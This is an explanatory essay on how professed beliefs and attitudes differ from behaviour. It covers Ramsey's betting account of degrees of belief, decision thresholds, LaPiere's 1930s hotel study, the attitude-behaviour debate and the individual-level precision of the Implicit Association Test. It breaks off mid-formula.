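# When what people and AI systems say they believe differs from what they act on

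## What it means to measure a belief by words or by actions

Most philosophers and psychologists use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. Nobody can observe another person's beliefs directly, so we have to infer them from outward signs. The two most obvious are what the person affirms when asked and what the person does. These usually agree, as when someone who says the shop shuts at six gets there before six. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have all tried to explain cases where words and actions differ. Researchers now make the same comparison for language models, which can state a probability and then make a decision that fits it badly.

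In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a driver called Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will close for a month. Ben realises at once that he will need another route, but on the next two mornings he drives towards the closed bridge. He also leaves no extra time for the longer commute, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning even though his new route passes the cleaners. If asked at breakfast, Ben would sincerely say that the bridge was closed, yet he drives as if it were open.

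A *professed belief* is what a person affirms when asked, sincerely or not. An *action-guiding belief* is the view of the world that best explains what the person does, given what the person wants. A *dissociation* occurs when two indicators of the same belief conflict, as Ben's answer and Ben's driving do. These terms leave open which of the two kinds should simply be called "belief", a question on which philosophers hold several incompatible theories. There is a practical reason to leave it open at the start, which is that defining belief as a tendency to act presupposes a connection between belief and behaviour. The psychology paper *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) avoids that definition because this connection is what it studies.

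### Judgments, tendencies and degrees

The word "believes" can refer to a passing event or a lasting condition. *Belief* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it. When the thought comes to mind and he consciously affirms it, he makes an *occurrent judgment*. The rest of the time he has only a *dispositional belief*, a tendency to act, feel and reason as if plaid ties were hideous. He has this tendency even while asleep, just as salt is soluble even when dry.

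A standing tendency of this kind has many parts. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2002) gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will say so in suitable circumstances, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. She will feel surprise if the shelf is empty, and she will infer that there is beer in the house. The list could continue indefinitely, so any single answer or act shows only a small part of what we would expect from someone with the belief. Ben made the occurrent judgment when he read the email, but on the next two mornings he lacked many of the other tendencies that go with the belief.

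Beliefs also vary in strength. In the encyclopedia's example, Jessie believes that the young Stalin spied on the Bolsheviks for the Tsar, but she regards this as speculation. She takes it for granted that her son is in school at the moment, while knowing she could be wrong, and she is nearly certain that the thing she is eating is a tomato. A *degree of belief* expresses this strength as a number from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. A claim that seems as likely to be true as false gets 0.5.

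### Ramsey's bets

It is hard to say what makes a number like 0.75 the right measure of how strongly a particular person believes something. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, answered by looking at action. His essay "Truth and Probability" treats partial belief as a basis for action. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) recounts that Ramsey seems to have felt the idea would stay indefinite until someone could say, at least in principle, how to measure it. He compared it to an interval of time, which also has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it.

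A bet can measure a person's belief by her actions. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. A buyer who gives the restaurant a probability $p$ of being open expects the ticket to return $p$ dollars on average. If she pays $x$ dollars, her expected gain is $p - x$, which is positive as long as $x$ is below $p$. The highest price she will pay, in dollars, is therefore her degree of belief. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents, and an observer who saw her stop there could infer a probability of 0.75 without asking her.

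In practice, the price someone will pay for a bet is an imperfect measure of belief. A buyer who dislikes risk may pay no more than 60 cents even though she thinks the restaurant is 75% likely to be open, so the price reflects both her confidence and her attitude to risk. It is also not obvious that assigning something a high probability amounts to believing it. A person with a ticket in a large, fair lottery may put the chance of losing at 0.9999 and still treat the result as an open question. She may simply believe that her son is at school, even though she is less confident of that. Ramsey himself revised his account of what the number is. "Truth and Probability" gave subjective probability a psychological reading, but his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the average value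 of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On that reading, a degree of belief is a number that makes a person's choices consistent, given what the person values.

### Why an action alone does not reveal a belief

It is hard to infer a belief from an action because the action also depends on what the person values and what else they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to equating beliefs with behaviour back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. A man who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also believes it will keep him dry and he minds getting wet. If he enjoys the rain, he leaves the umbrella at home even though he still believes it will rain. Observers also attribute acts to the wrong beliefs. A person who skips a vaccination may think that the authorities use vaccines to control the population, but, as Granados Samayoa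 and Albarracín point out, may equally think that the appointment will take too long or that the needle will hurt.

Charles Manski's *Measuring Expectations* (2004) gives a numerical example of this problem. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagines some proposers who care only about their own payoff and others who care equally about both players' payoffs, which he models as maximising the product of the two. He pairs each type with three possible expectations about how the responder will react. With 10 dollars to divide, each combination of preferences and expectations determines the best offer.

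| What the proposer expects | Best offer if the proposer cares only about their own payoff | Best offer if the proposer cares about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance climbs from one half to certainty as the offer goes from 0 to 5 dollars | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Chance of acceptance climbs from zero to certainty as the offer goes from 0 to 5 dollars | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Chance of acceptance climbs from zero to certainty as the offer goes from 0 to 10 dollars | 5.00 | 6.67 |

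The selfish proposer in the bottom row keeps $10 - c$ dollars if the responder accepts an offer of $c$ dollars, which he expects to happen with probability $c/10$. His expected payoff is $(10-c)\,c/10$, which is largest at $c = 5$. He offers an even split because he wants the most money for himself and thinks a lower offer is too likely to be rejected. Four of the six types make that offer, so someone who sees only the offer cannot tell whether the proposer is fair-minded. Knowing that the proposer is selfish narrows the possibilities, but an offer of 5 dollars still fits two quite different expectations about the responder.

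Economists had usually got round this by assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct, so that only their preferences had to be inferred. Manski found the assumption implausible, since ordinary people face the same shortage of data as the economists who study them. If researchers are wrong about people's expectations, they will also be wrong about their preferences. In his model of schooling, a researcher who wrongly assumes that young people consider their own ability when estimating the returns to education may conclude that they do not care about those returns. Manski proposed asking people for their expectations directly. A survey can ask a worker for the percent chance that she will lose her job next year, and a researcher can then combine that *elicited probability* with data on what she does. There are also rules that pay respondents for accurate probabilities. The method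 depends on people's answers faithfully describing what they think. Manski mostly did not question whether they do, and if they do not, combining them with data on choices will not fix the analysis.

### The decision threshold

To compare an elicited probability with an act, one has to know how probable an event must be before the act makes sense. For a simple precaution the calculation takes two lines. Let the precaution cost $c$, whether or not the bad event happens, and let it avert a loss $L$ if the event does happen, with $L$ larger than $c$. A person who thinks the event has probability $p$ and does nothing faces an expected cost of $pL$, the expression that Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, use for people who get no warning of a hazard. A person who takes the precaution pays $c$ for certain. The precaution is worth taking when

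$$c < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > p^* = \frac{c}{L}.$$

The ratio $p^*$ is the *decision threshold*. It depends on the costs, not on how likely the event is. The threshold is low when a precaution is cheap and the loss it guards against is serious, so people who are confident that their house will not burn down can still sensibly buy fire insurance.

Now suppose a woman says that rain is 10% likely and takes her umbrella. She rates the nuisance of carrying it at $c = 1$ and a soaking at $L = 20$ on the same scale, so her threshold for taking it is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of rain. Her words and her act are consistent, because her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.1 × 20 = 2, twice the nuisance of carrying it. An onlooker who concluded from the umbrella that she doesn't believe her own forecast would be mistaken. If she rated a soaking at only 5, her threshold would rise to 1/5,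 or 20%, and her expected loss without the umbrella would be 0.5, half the nuisance of carrying it. A 10% chance of rain would then not justify the umbrella, and either her number or her act would need some other explanation.

Even in the consistent case, her carrying the umbrella shows only that she puts the chance of rain above 5%, which would be true whether she put it at 6% or 90%. To narrow the range, an observer would have to see what she does when different amounts are at stake. If she carries the umbrella when a soaking would mean a loss of 12 and leaves it behind when the loss would be 8, with the same forecast each time, her degree of belief lies between 1/12 and 1/8, or roughly between 8% and 13%. That fits her stated 10% fairly well. Ramsey's bet is the simplest form of this procedure. The ticket's price is $c$, the prize is $L$, and the experimenter raises the price until the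 buyer declines to buy.

The formula assumes that the umbrella prevents all the damage and that the woman weighs each outcome by its probability. If the umbrella prevented only half the damage, the threshold would double.

### Other explanations for an apparent gap

A person or AI system may say one thing and do another without having a divided belief. The mismatch has five other common explanations: the answer was insincere, the answer and the act carried different stakes, the belief changed between the two measurements, the measurements were noisy, or the question and the act concerned different propositions. We check every case in the following sections against these explanations.

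Answering a question is itself an act that can help or harm the person who answers. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had strong reasons not to say so. Schwitzgebel gives a more everyday example, in which Joe is stingy with his beer and tells guests he has none. Joe's words don't match his trips to the fridge, but he believes throughout that he has beer. Asking in private or anonymously can weaken the motive to mislead, though some people will also adjust their answers to please the questioner or to look good to themselves.

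An observer who misjudges the stakes can find an inconsistency between words and actions where there is none. This happens if the observer assumes that getting soaked is a loss of 5 for the woman with the umbrella, when for her it is a loss of 20. The mistake is easy to make when answering requires nothing but acting requires a great deal, or when an act requires almost nothing and guards against something terrible. Other motives can also mislead the observer. A skater who thinks the ice is dangerously thin would normally warn the others, but he might not if he wanted them to fall in.

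A person's belief may change between saying something and acting. If the woman gave her 10% at breakfast and saw black clouds at noon, carrying an umbrella at one o'clock is consistent with her earlier answer. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom argues that degrees of belief may also be highly sensitive to context. On his account, a person who calmly says that death is not bad, and later trembles when his own seems imminent, may have had a different degree of belief on each occasion. The obvious test is to measure belief both ways at the same moment and in the same setting, but this is often difficult because being asked about a danger is rarely much like facing it.

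Measurement error can make a person's words and actions appear to differ when her belief hasn't changed. She may say the chance of rain is 10% on one occasion and 15% on another because people are vague about such numbers. If she takes an umbrella whenever she thinks the chance is above 12%, only one of those answers will match what she does. Actions are noisy too, since people forget umbrellas they meant to take. Comparing one answer with one act therefore gives only weak evidence, and the case for a dissociation is stronger when the mismatch recurs.

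The last alternative is that the question and the act were about different things. The psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) held that an attitude and a behaviour each have a target, an action, a context and a time. Their review of the research, *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, concluded that the two are strongly related only when at least the target and the action match. Beliefs need to be matched to actions in the same way. A parent can believe that a vaccine is safe but doubt that vaccinating will protect her family, because the first belief is about a substance and the second is about the result of an action. A survey that asked only about safety would make her look inconsistent if she did not vaccinate.

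These alternative explanations can be overused. An observer who can set $L$ to whatever value makes the umbrella sensible will never find anyone inconsistent. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about the excuses we allow when people don't act as their beliefs would suggest. If we allowed every excuse, no evidence could refute a claim about what someone believes. So an alternative explanation needs independent evidence, such as a separate measure of the stakes or some sign that the person had a reason to lie.

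Ben passes most of these checks. He has no motive to lie about the bridge and nothing to gain from the detour. The email and the drive concern the same bridge in the same month. He makes the mistake two days running, which makes a single random slip less likely, though two mornings are not many. It is harder to tell from these checks whether he had, in some sense, changed his mind by the time he was driving. Nobody asked him then, and asking would probably have made him turn around.

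## Hotels and restaurants that served guests they said they would refuse

Between 1930 and 1932 the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was strong and partly written into law, and LaPiere worried about how the couple would be treated. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of University of Frankfurt lecture slides on the study, they visited 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafés. One auto-camp, which LaPiere called "rather inferior", turned them away. He thought 72 of the restaurants treated the couple better than they would an ordinary customer.

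Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to the establishments and asked, "Will you accept members of the Chinese race as guests in your establishment?" Of the 250 he wrote to, 128 replied: 118 said no, 9 were unsure and 1 said yes. He also collected 128 replies from places the couple had never visited. These were almost the same, with 113 noes, 14 unsure and 1 yes, so the visits don't seem to have made the owners less willing to accept Chinese guests.

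Only one place had refused the couple, so at least 117 of the 118 that wrote "no" had served them. Almost half the establishments never answered, but even if all of those would have written "yes", at least 117 of the 250 that served the couple, or 47%, still said they would refuse.

LaPiere published the results in 1934, and later writers usually cite them as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, call this a common misreading. For LaPiere an attitude was a tendency to act in a certain way, so the staff had shown their attitudes by serving the guests, and the questionnaire had failed to measure them. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further and calls the worry about attitudes and behaviour nonsense, because we infer attitudes only from behaviour. Most psychologists use "attitude" to mean an evaluation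 of something as good or bad, and in that sense it is an open question whether attitudes and actions agree.

### Who answered, and whom they had in mind

The most damaging flaw is that the person who wrote the letter may not have been the person who met the couple. A waiter or desk clerk served them, while an owner or manager probably handled the post. If so, the two people held different views, and neither was inconsistent. The psychologist Dillehay raised this objection in 1973, and it can't be ruled out from the study's design.

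The six-month delay matters less. Attitudes can change in that time, but it would be odd for more than a hundred establishments to turn against Chinese guests in the same half-year. Clerks might also have been deferring to LaPiere, who was a white professor, but the couple got service 31 times when he wasn't with them.

The letter also asked about "members of the Chinese race," which encouraged owners to picture a stereotype. The clerks met two charming, well-dressed people who spoke unaccented English and usually had an educated white man with them. Ajzen and colleagues pointed out in 1970 that a matching question would have had to include all these details, according to the University of Frankfurt slides. An owner could honestly have answered no to LaPiere's question and yes to that one.

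So the letters were a very poor guide to how these establishments would treat this couple, but they reveal little about whether any one person held conflicting views. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) judged the study fairly robust but impossible to repeat today. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar study from 2012, in which Howerton, Meltzer and Olson emailed bed-and-breakfasts to ask about a honeymoon booking. Owners declined or ignored the request more often when it came from a man with a male partner than from a heterosexual couple, though they made no such distinction among women. When the researchers telephoned a different set of bed-and-breakfasts, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. The emails and calls both asked for a real booking,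 which removes one of the problems with LaPiere's study, but the researchers didn't compare the same owner's response to each.

### Wicker's review

In 1937 the psychologist Stephen Corey asked students what they thought of cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes barely correlated with how much they cheated. (A correlation of 0 means one measure doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step.) By the late 1960s at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with observed behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed these studies in 1969 and reported that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often near zero. He doubted that people have stable underlying attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do.

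Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, write that Wicker's review caused "a real fracas among scholars". Herbert Kelman objected that Wicker had relied on experiments and neglected surveys, where attitudes and behaviour matched much more closely. Others suspected that people had hidden their real attitudes to look respectable. If that fully explained the mismatch, disguised questions or bodily signs such as sweating should have predicted behaviour better than direct questions did. Ajzen and colleagues report that the few studies that checked found the reverse. This is evidence against insincerity as the general explanation, but it is weak because many of the disguised measures were very unreliable.

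### Campbell's hurdles

Six years before Wicker's review, the psychologist Donald Campbell had argued that a pattern like LaPiere's need not be inconsistent. Refusing a guest by letter is easy because nobody is there to take offence, while refusing a polite couple at the desk means an awkward scene and a lost sale. Campbell compared the two refusals to hurdles of different heights. A moderately prejudiced keeper clears the low one by refusing in a letter, but fails at the high one and serves the couple.

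Let $a$ be the strength of a keeper's disposition to refuse Chinese guests, and suppose she refuses whenever $a$ exceeds the height of the hurdle. If refusing by letter is a hurdle of height 2 and refusing in person is a hurdle of height 8, a keeper with $a = 5$ refuses by letter but serves the guests in person, and the same disposition produces both acts. No keeper would refuse in person and accept by letter, because $a$ would have to be above 8 and no higher than 2.

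The table sorts keepers by what they did on each occasion. One column uses LaPiere's totals without the nine unsure replies, and the other shows 100 hypothetical keepers who all behave as Campbell's argument predicts.

| Refuses by letter (low hurdle) | Refuses in person (high hurdle) | What this suggests | LaPiere's establishments | 100 imagined keepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Little prejudice | 0 or 1 | 10 |
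| Yes | No | Moderate prejudice | 117 or 118 | 80 |
| Yes | Yes | Strong prejudice | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| No | Yes | **True contradiction** | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Nearly all of LaPiere's establishments fall in the second row, which Campbell's argument allows, and at most one is a true contradiction. The imagined keepers also show why a low correlation is weak evidence of inconsistency. Not one of them contradicts herself, yet the correlation between refusing by letter and refusing in person is only

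$$\frac{10 \times 10 - 80 \times 0}{\sqrt{90 \times 10 \times 10 \times 90}} = \frac{100}{900} \approx 0.11.$$

That is well within the range that led Wicker to doubt whether attitudes exist.

In a study from Wicker's period, Linn asked white women whether they would pose with a Black man for a photograph that would circulate widely, and later asked them to consent to a real one. Kruglanski and colleagues report that 59% showed a discrepancy, and that it was largest among the women who had expressed the most positive attitudes. Hurdles would produce this pattern, because agreeing in theory is the low hurdle and only a woman who has cleared it can fail at the next one.

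Kaiser and colleagues (2010) revived Campbell's idea as a formal model in which behaviour depends on a person's attitude and the difficulty of the act. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, call the relation compensatory, meaning that a strong enough attitude makes up for high difficulty. The difficulty of an act, like the stakes in the umbrella example, needs independent evidence. Researchers can compare many acts and check that the ones most people find hard are also hard for nearly everyone else. LaPiere had only two acts, so his data can't provide that check.

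It is also unclear how an act's difficulty affects the correlation between attitudes and behaviour. Wallace and colleagues (2005) pooled 466 results and found that attitudes predicted behaviour less well when the behaviour was difficult or when people were under social pressure to perform it. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, still called the question controversial, with three competing models of the effect.

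Campbell's argument also leaves out that the letter, besides being an act of exclusion, was a statement about what the establishment would do, and for this couple it was wrong. A keeper can have a steady level of prejudice and still be mistaken about how she will behave when a guest arrives.

### Matching the question to the act

Ajzen and Fishbein replied to Wicker that researchers had been asking about one thing and observing another. They argued that measures of attitude and behavior should match in target, action, context and time, and that many of the studies Wicker reviewed fell far short of this. In one, Himelstein and Moore measured white participants' attitudes to African Americans, then recorded whether they would sign a petition for longer library hours after seeing a Black or a white person sign it or refuse to. Participants' views on library hours could easily matter more than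 their views on race.

Davidson and Jaccard (1979) showed the effect of matching questions about attitudes to the behavior being predicted. They asked married women increasingly specific questions and followed their use of the contraceptive pill for two years. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated at .08 with pill use. The correlation was .32 for attitudes to oral contraceptives, .53 for attitudes to using them, and .57 for attitudes to using them in the next two years. Most of the increase came from naming the pill and then asking about using it, while adding the time period made little difference.

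Across the studies in their 1977 review, Ajzen and Fishbein found a correlation of .83 between how well the measures of attitude and behaviour matched and how strongly the two were related. Because they had proposed the principle, a meta-analysis by Stephen Kraus (1995) is better evidence. Kraus combined eight studies that varied the match and held everything else constant. Attitudes to the act itself correlated with behaviour at .54 on average, compared with .13 for general attitudes. The lower figure is close to the average of about .15 given for Wicker's review in the University of Frankfurt slides. Wicker's numbers were about right for general attitudes and single acts, but they didn't justify giving up on attitudes altogether.

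General attitudes predict behaviour better when researchers count many acts instead of one. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and whether they had done each of 100 religious acts. The attitudes were mostly poor predictors of any single act, but their correlations with the total ranged from .61 to .71. One devout person gives money and another organises the church picnic, so a researcher who measured only donations would underestimate the second person's devotion.

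Some of these figures overstate how well words predict deeds, because participants reported their own behaviour. This was true of the 100 religious acts and of several of the studies of exercise and drug use that Ajzen and colleagues cite. A person who wants to seem devout can exaggerate both their attitudes and their actions.

Once researchers had established that attitudes sometimes predict behaviour, they studied when. Sivacek and Crano (1982) asked students about a proposed compulsory exam and gave them chances to campaign against it. The correlations between attitude and single acts ran from .24 to .42 among the students the exam would affect least, and from .60 to .74 among those it would affect most. Regan and Fazio (1977) found that people's interest in types of puzzle had a correlation above .5 with their later choices if they had tried the puzzles, and about .2 if they had only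 seen solved examples. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski report in *Understanding Implicit Bias* that voters' attitudes to Reagan and Mondale in 1984 accounted for 80% of the variation in voting among people who answered questions about the candidates quickly, and 44% among those who answered slowly. These results fit the conclusion of the review *Attitudes and behavior* that most studies find a real relationship, but one too weak for researchers to use people's answers instead of watching what they do.

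### When a particular belief affects behaviour

The figures above are for attitudes, and those for beliefs are lower. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín cite a synthesis of meta-analyses that put the average correlation between a belief and a behaviour at .17 overall, .11 for health and .07 for the environment. Even a correlation of .17 means that a belief accounts for about 3% of the variation in what people do. They give the example of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many of the attackers believed that a "deep state" had conspired against Donald Trump, but many more Americans held similar views and did not take part.

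We should expect a small correlation if people weigh several beliefs together. In Ajzen and Fishbein's theory, a person's attitude to an act is the sum of the values they place on its expected outcomes, each multiplied by how likely they think it is. Suppose a woman thinks a vaccine is 90% likely to protect her, which she values at +3, and 30% likely to cause side effects, which she values at −2. Her total is 0.9 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.1. Even if she came to think side effects twice as likely, the total would only fall to 1.5 and she would still get vaccinated.

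Granados Samayoa and Albarracín doubt that people always make this calculation. They propose that a belief causes behaviour only when the person makes a *belief-to-behaviour inference*, reasoning from the belief to an action. How much reasoning this takes depends on the kind of belief. An existence belief is that something is real, such as climate change. A descriptive belief is that something has a certain quality, as in "the vaccine is safe", and an outcome belief is that something will have a certain effect, as in "vaccinating will protect my family". It takes little reasoning to get from that outcome belief to making an appointment. Someone who believes only that climate change is real has to work out what causes it, which of her own habits contribute and whether changing them would help.

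The theory predicts that people are more likely to make the inference when they are deciding what to do than when they only want information. It also predicts that distraction disrupts long chains of reasoning more than short ones. With practice, an inference can become automatic. People may act on whichever belief comes to mind without combining it with their other beliefs, so the same person can act in contradictory ways on different occasions.

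The low correlations don't show that this account is right, since they would also appear if behaviour depended mostly on other things. Access to health services, for example, strongly influences whether people follow health advice. A more direct test would be to give two groups the same facts about a vaccine, telling one to prepare for a quiz and the other to decide whether to have the injection. If this account is right, beliefs about the vaccine should predict later vaccination more accurately in the second group than in the first.

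## The Implicit Association Test and how precisely it scores one person

Psychologists have reason to distrust what people say about their attitudes, because people may hide attitudes they are ashamed of or have attitudes they don't know about. An *explicit measure* asks people directly for their view, so both problems can affect it. An *implicit measure* infers an attitude from a person's speed or errors on a task.

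The psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji were mainly concerned with the second problem. In 1995 they proposed that past experience can influence people's judgments even when they can't recall or report it. They also called for a way to measure this influence in individuals, perhaps from reaction times, according to *Implicit association tests for all* (Santos, Do Bú and colleagues, 2026). Greenwald and two colleagues published such a measure in 1998. Their Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a sorting task that compares how fast people respond when different pairs of categories share a key. Researchers have used it in more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles, according to *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021).

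The best-known version of the test is about race, and its results seem to show a large gap between what people say and how they respond. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) describes 732,881 people who took it online and also stated their preferences. On average, their stated preferences favoured White people over Black people by 0.31 standard deviations, and their IAT scores did so by 0.86. These averages can't show which individuals have a dissociation. To find that out, we need to know how precise a single person's score is, whatever it measures.

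### Seven blocks and one score

A person taking the race IAT sorts faces as Black or White and words as good or bad, using one key on the left of the keyboard and one on the right. The test has seven blocks of trials.

| Block | What the person sorts | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faces | White | Black | 20 |
| 2 | Words | Good | Bad | 20 |
| 3 | Faces and words | White or good | Black or bad | 20 |
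| 4 | Faces and words | White or good | Black or bad | 40 |
| 5 | Faces | Black | White | 20 |
| 6 | Faces and words | Black or good | White or bad | 20 |
| 7 | Faces and words | Black or good | White or bad | 40 |

Two categories should be easier to sort with the same key if the person already associates them. Someone who associates good things more with White people than with Black people should therefore be faster in blocks 3 and 4 than in blocks 6 and 7. Researchers usually give half the participants the two pairings in the opposite order, because the order can affect the result.

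The *D score* summarises the difference in speed. Researchers discard the three blocks that contain only faces or only words, along with any response that took more than ten seconds. They also exclude anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since they are usually pressing keys without trying to be right. When someone presses the wrong key, the clock normally runs until they press the right one. The researchers then pair block 3 with block 6 and block 4 with block 7, and for each pair they divide the difference between the average times by the standard deviation of all the times in the two blocks. The D score is the average of the two results.

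Suppose a woman averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 920 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 300 across both. In the longer blocks she averages 700 and 775, with a standard deviation of 250. Her score is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{920-800}{300} + \frac{775-700}{250}\right) = \frac{0.40 + 0.30}{2} = 0.35.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation stops people from getting extreme scores just because they are slow. If a man took twice as long as this woman on every trial, his differences and his standard deviations would both double, so his score would also be 0.35. Scores can run from −2 to 2, and positive ones indicate a preference for White people. Project Implicit, a website where anyone can take an IAT, used to call 0.15 a weak bias, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. The woman's "moderate bias" comes from differences of 120 and 75 milliseconds, while her individual responses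 typically vary by two to four times as much.

These labels also assume that a score of 0 means no preference. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true neutral point on the race test is about half a standard deviation above 0, so the test overstates how many people prefer White people. Dario Cvencek and colleagues defended the usual zero with 36 studies, each with three related IATs. A theory of how people's associations fit together predicts that when a group averages zero on one of the three tests, its scores on the other two will be uncorrelated. The data fitted this prediction almost exactly, which is good evidence for the usual zero if the theory is right.

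Avoiding direct questions doesn't entirely prevent faking. Greenwald and Lai report that few people succeed when researchers simply ask them to fake a result, but most can do it once someone tells them to slow down in one of the two pairings. Greenwald and Lai think few people try to fake a result.

### Reliability within one sitting and between sittings

Psychologists use two main measures of reliability. *Internal consistency* is how closely the parts of a test agree within one sitting. To estimate it, a researcher can split each person's trials into two random halves, calculate a D score from each half and correlate the two scores across people. *Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A test can have high internal consistency but low test-retest reliability. For example, the ten items on a hunger questionnaire may agree closely before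 lunch but give a quite different total afterward.

Greenwald and Lai pooled published reliability figures for the IAT and found that internal consistency averaged .80 across 257 results, while test-retest reliability averaged .50 across 58. The .80 average may be too high for some versions of the test, since Santos and colleagues cite 2023 research in which correlations between halves of the test ranged from .57 to .74.

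Greenwald and colleagues interpret the .80 average as the share of variation in scores within one sitting that isn't random noise, and the .50 average as the share that lasts from one sitting to the next. So about 20% of the variation is noise from trial to trial, 50% is stable across sittings, and the remaining 30% is consistent during one sitting but different at the next. The stable half may not all reflect attitude. For example, Santos and colleagues note that IAT scores also depend on how easily a person switches between mental tasks.

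A test-retest reliability of .50 is enough for comparing groups, because errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in an average. Even Greenwald, who invented the IAT, and his colleagues say this reliability is too low to diagnose a person's attitude from a single test, and most of the experts who reviewed their paper's recommendations had published work favourable to the IAT.

### The margin of error around one person's score

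The *standard error of measurement* turns a reliability figure into a margin of error for one person:

$$\text{SEM} = SD \times \sqrt{1 - r}.$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of scores across people and $r$ is the test-retest reliability. The standard error is zero if $r$ is 1, meaning people keep exactly the same position relative to each other when retested, and it equals $SD$ if $r$ is 0. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

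For the people who took the race test online, a reliability of .50 gives a standard error of √0.5, or about 0.71 standard deviations, and a margin of 1.96 × 0.71, or about 1.39. Someone with the average score of 0.86 therefore has an interval from −0.53 to 2.25. This includes zero, so the test can't show that this person has any preference. The average of all 732,881 scores has a standard error of only about 0.001.

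Researchers can also use internal consistency in the formula. With .80 instead of .50, the same person's interval runs from −0.02 to 1.74. It is narrower because it estimates only how the person would have scored in that same sitting without trial-to-trial noise. The wider interval estimates the person's usual score.

The formula gives everyone the same margin of error, although some people respond much more steadily than others. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, instead calculated a separate interval for each person. They used data from 23,413 visitors to Project Implicit, who had taken various tests about race, politics and self-esteem. Cummins and Hussey compared six implicit measures, each of which at least 6,000 people had completed:

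- the standard IAT
- the Brief IAT, a shorter version with simpler instructions
- the single-target IAT, which tests one group at a time instead of comparing two
- the go/no-go association task, in which people press a key for some categories and do nothing for the others
- evaluative priming, which shows a face or word and then times how fast people sort a second word as good or bad
- the affect misattribution procedure, which shows a face or word and then asks people to judge an ambiguous symbol

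They calculated their intervals by *bootstrapping*. They drew a new set of trials at random from one person's recorded trials, allowing repeats, and calculated the score again. They did this 2,000 times for each person and used the spread of the results to estimate how far chance could have moved the original score. To put all six tests on one scale, they scored each as the probability that a random response from one type of block would be larger than a random response from the other type, so 0.5 means no effect.

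All six measures gave wide intervals, but the standard IAT was the best at detecting scores that differed from zero. It detected them in 12 percentage points more people than the Brief IAT, 30 more than the single-target version, 49 more than affect misattribution, 57 more than the go/no-go task and 58 more than evaluative priming. It was also the best at telling two people apart. Cummins and Hussey suggest that it may have done better because it has many trials, includes practice blocks and uses response times.

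They also calculated intervals for the race IAT at each of Project Implicit's old cut-offs.

| D score | Project Implicit's old label | 95% interval | What the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bias | −0.38 to 0.38 | Moderate bias in either direction |
| 0.15 | Weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 | Weak bias against White people to moderate bias for them |
| 0.35 | Moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 | Almost no bias to strong bias |
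| 0.65 | Strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 | Moderate to strong bias |

The woman with a D score of 0.35 is just inside the range where the test can detect any bias, and her true score could be anywhere from almost nothing to strong. A visitor could have had a moderate bias even though the website reported none. Distinguishing a weak bias from a moderate one would require intervals no wider than 0.4, and the narrowest in the table is 0.58 wide. Project Implicit was still giving visitors these labels in January 2023. It changed its feedback after Cummins and Hussey released an early version of their paper, and they have welcomed the new wording as more accurate.

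Even these intervals are probably too narrow for many purposes. Bootstrapping uses only the trials from one sitting, so it leaves out the 30% of variation that is consistent within a day but doesn't last to the next. An earlier estimate by Ulrich Schimmack used the test's validity instead of its reliability and gave a much wider range, from −0.51 to 1.11 for a score of 0.30.

Taking the test several times makes the result more precise. Greenwald and colleagues compare this to blood pressure, which researchers measure two or three times because a single reading is unreliable. If one test has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ tests should have reliability

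$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

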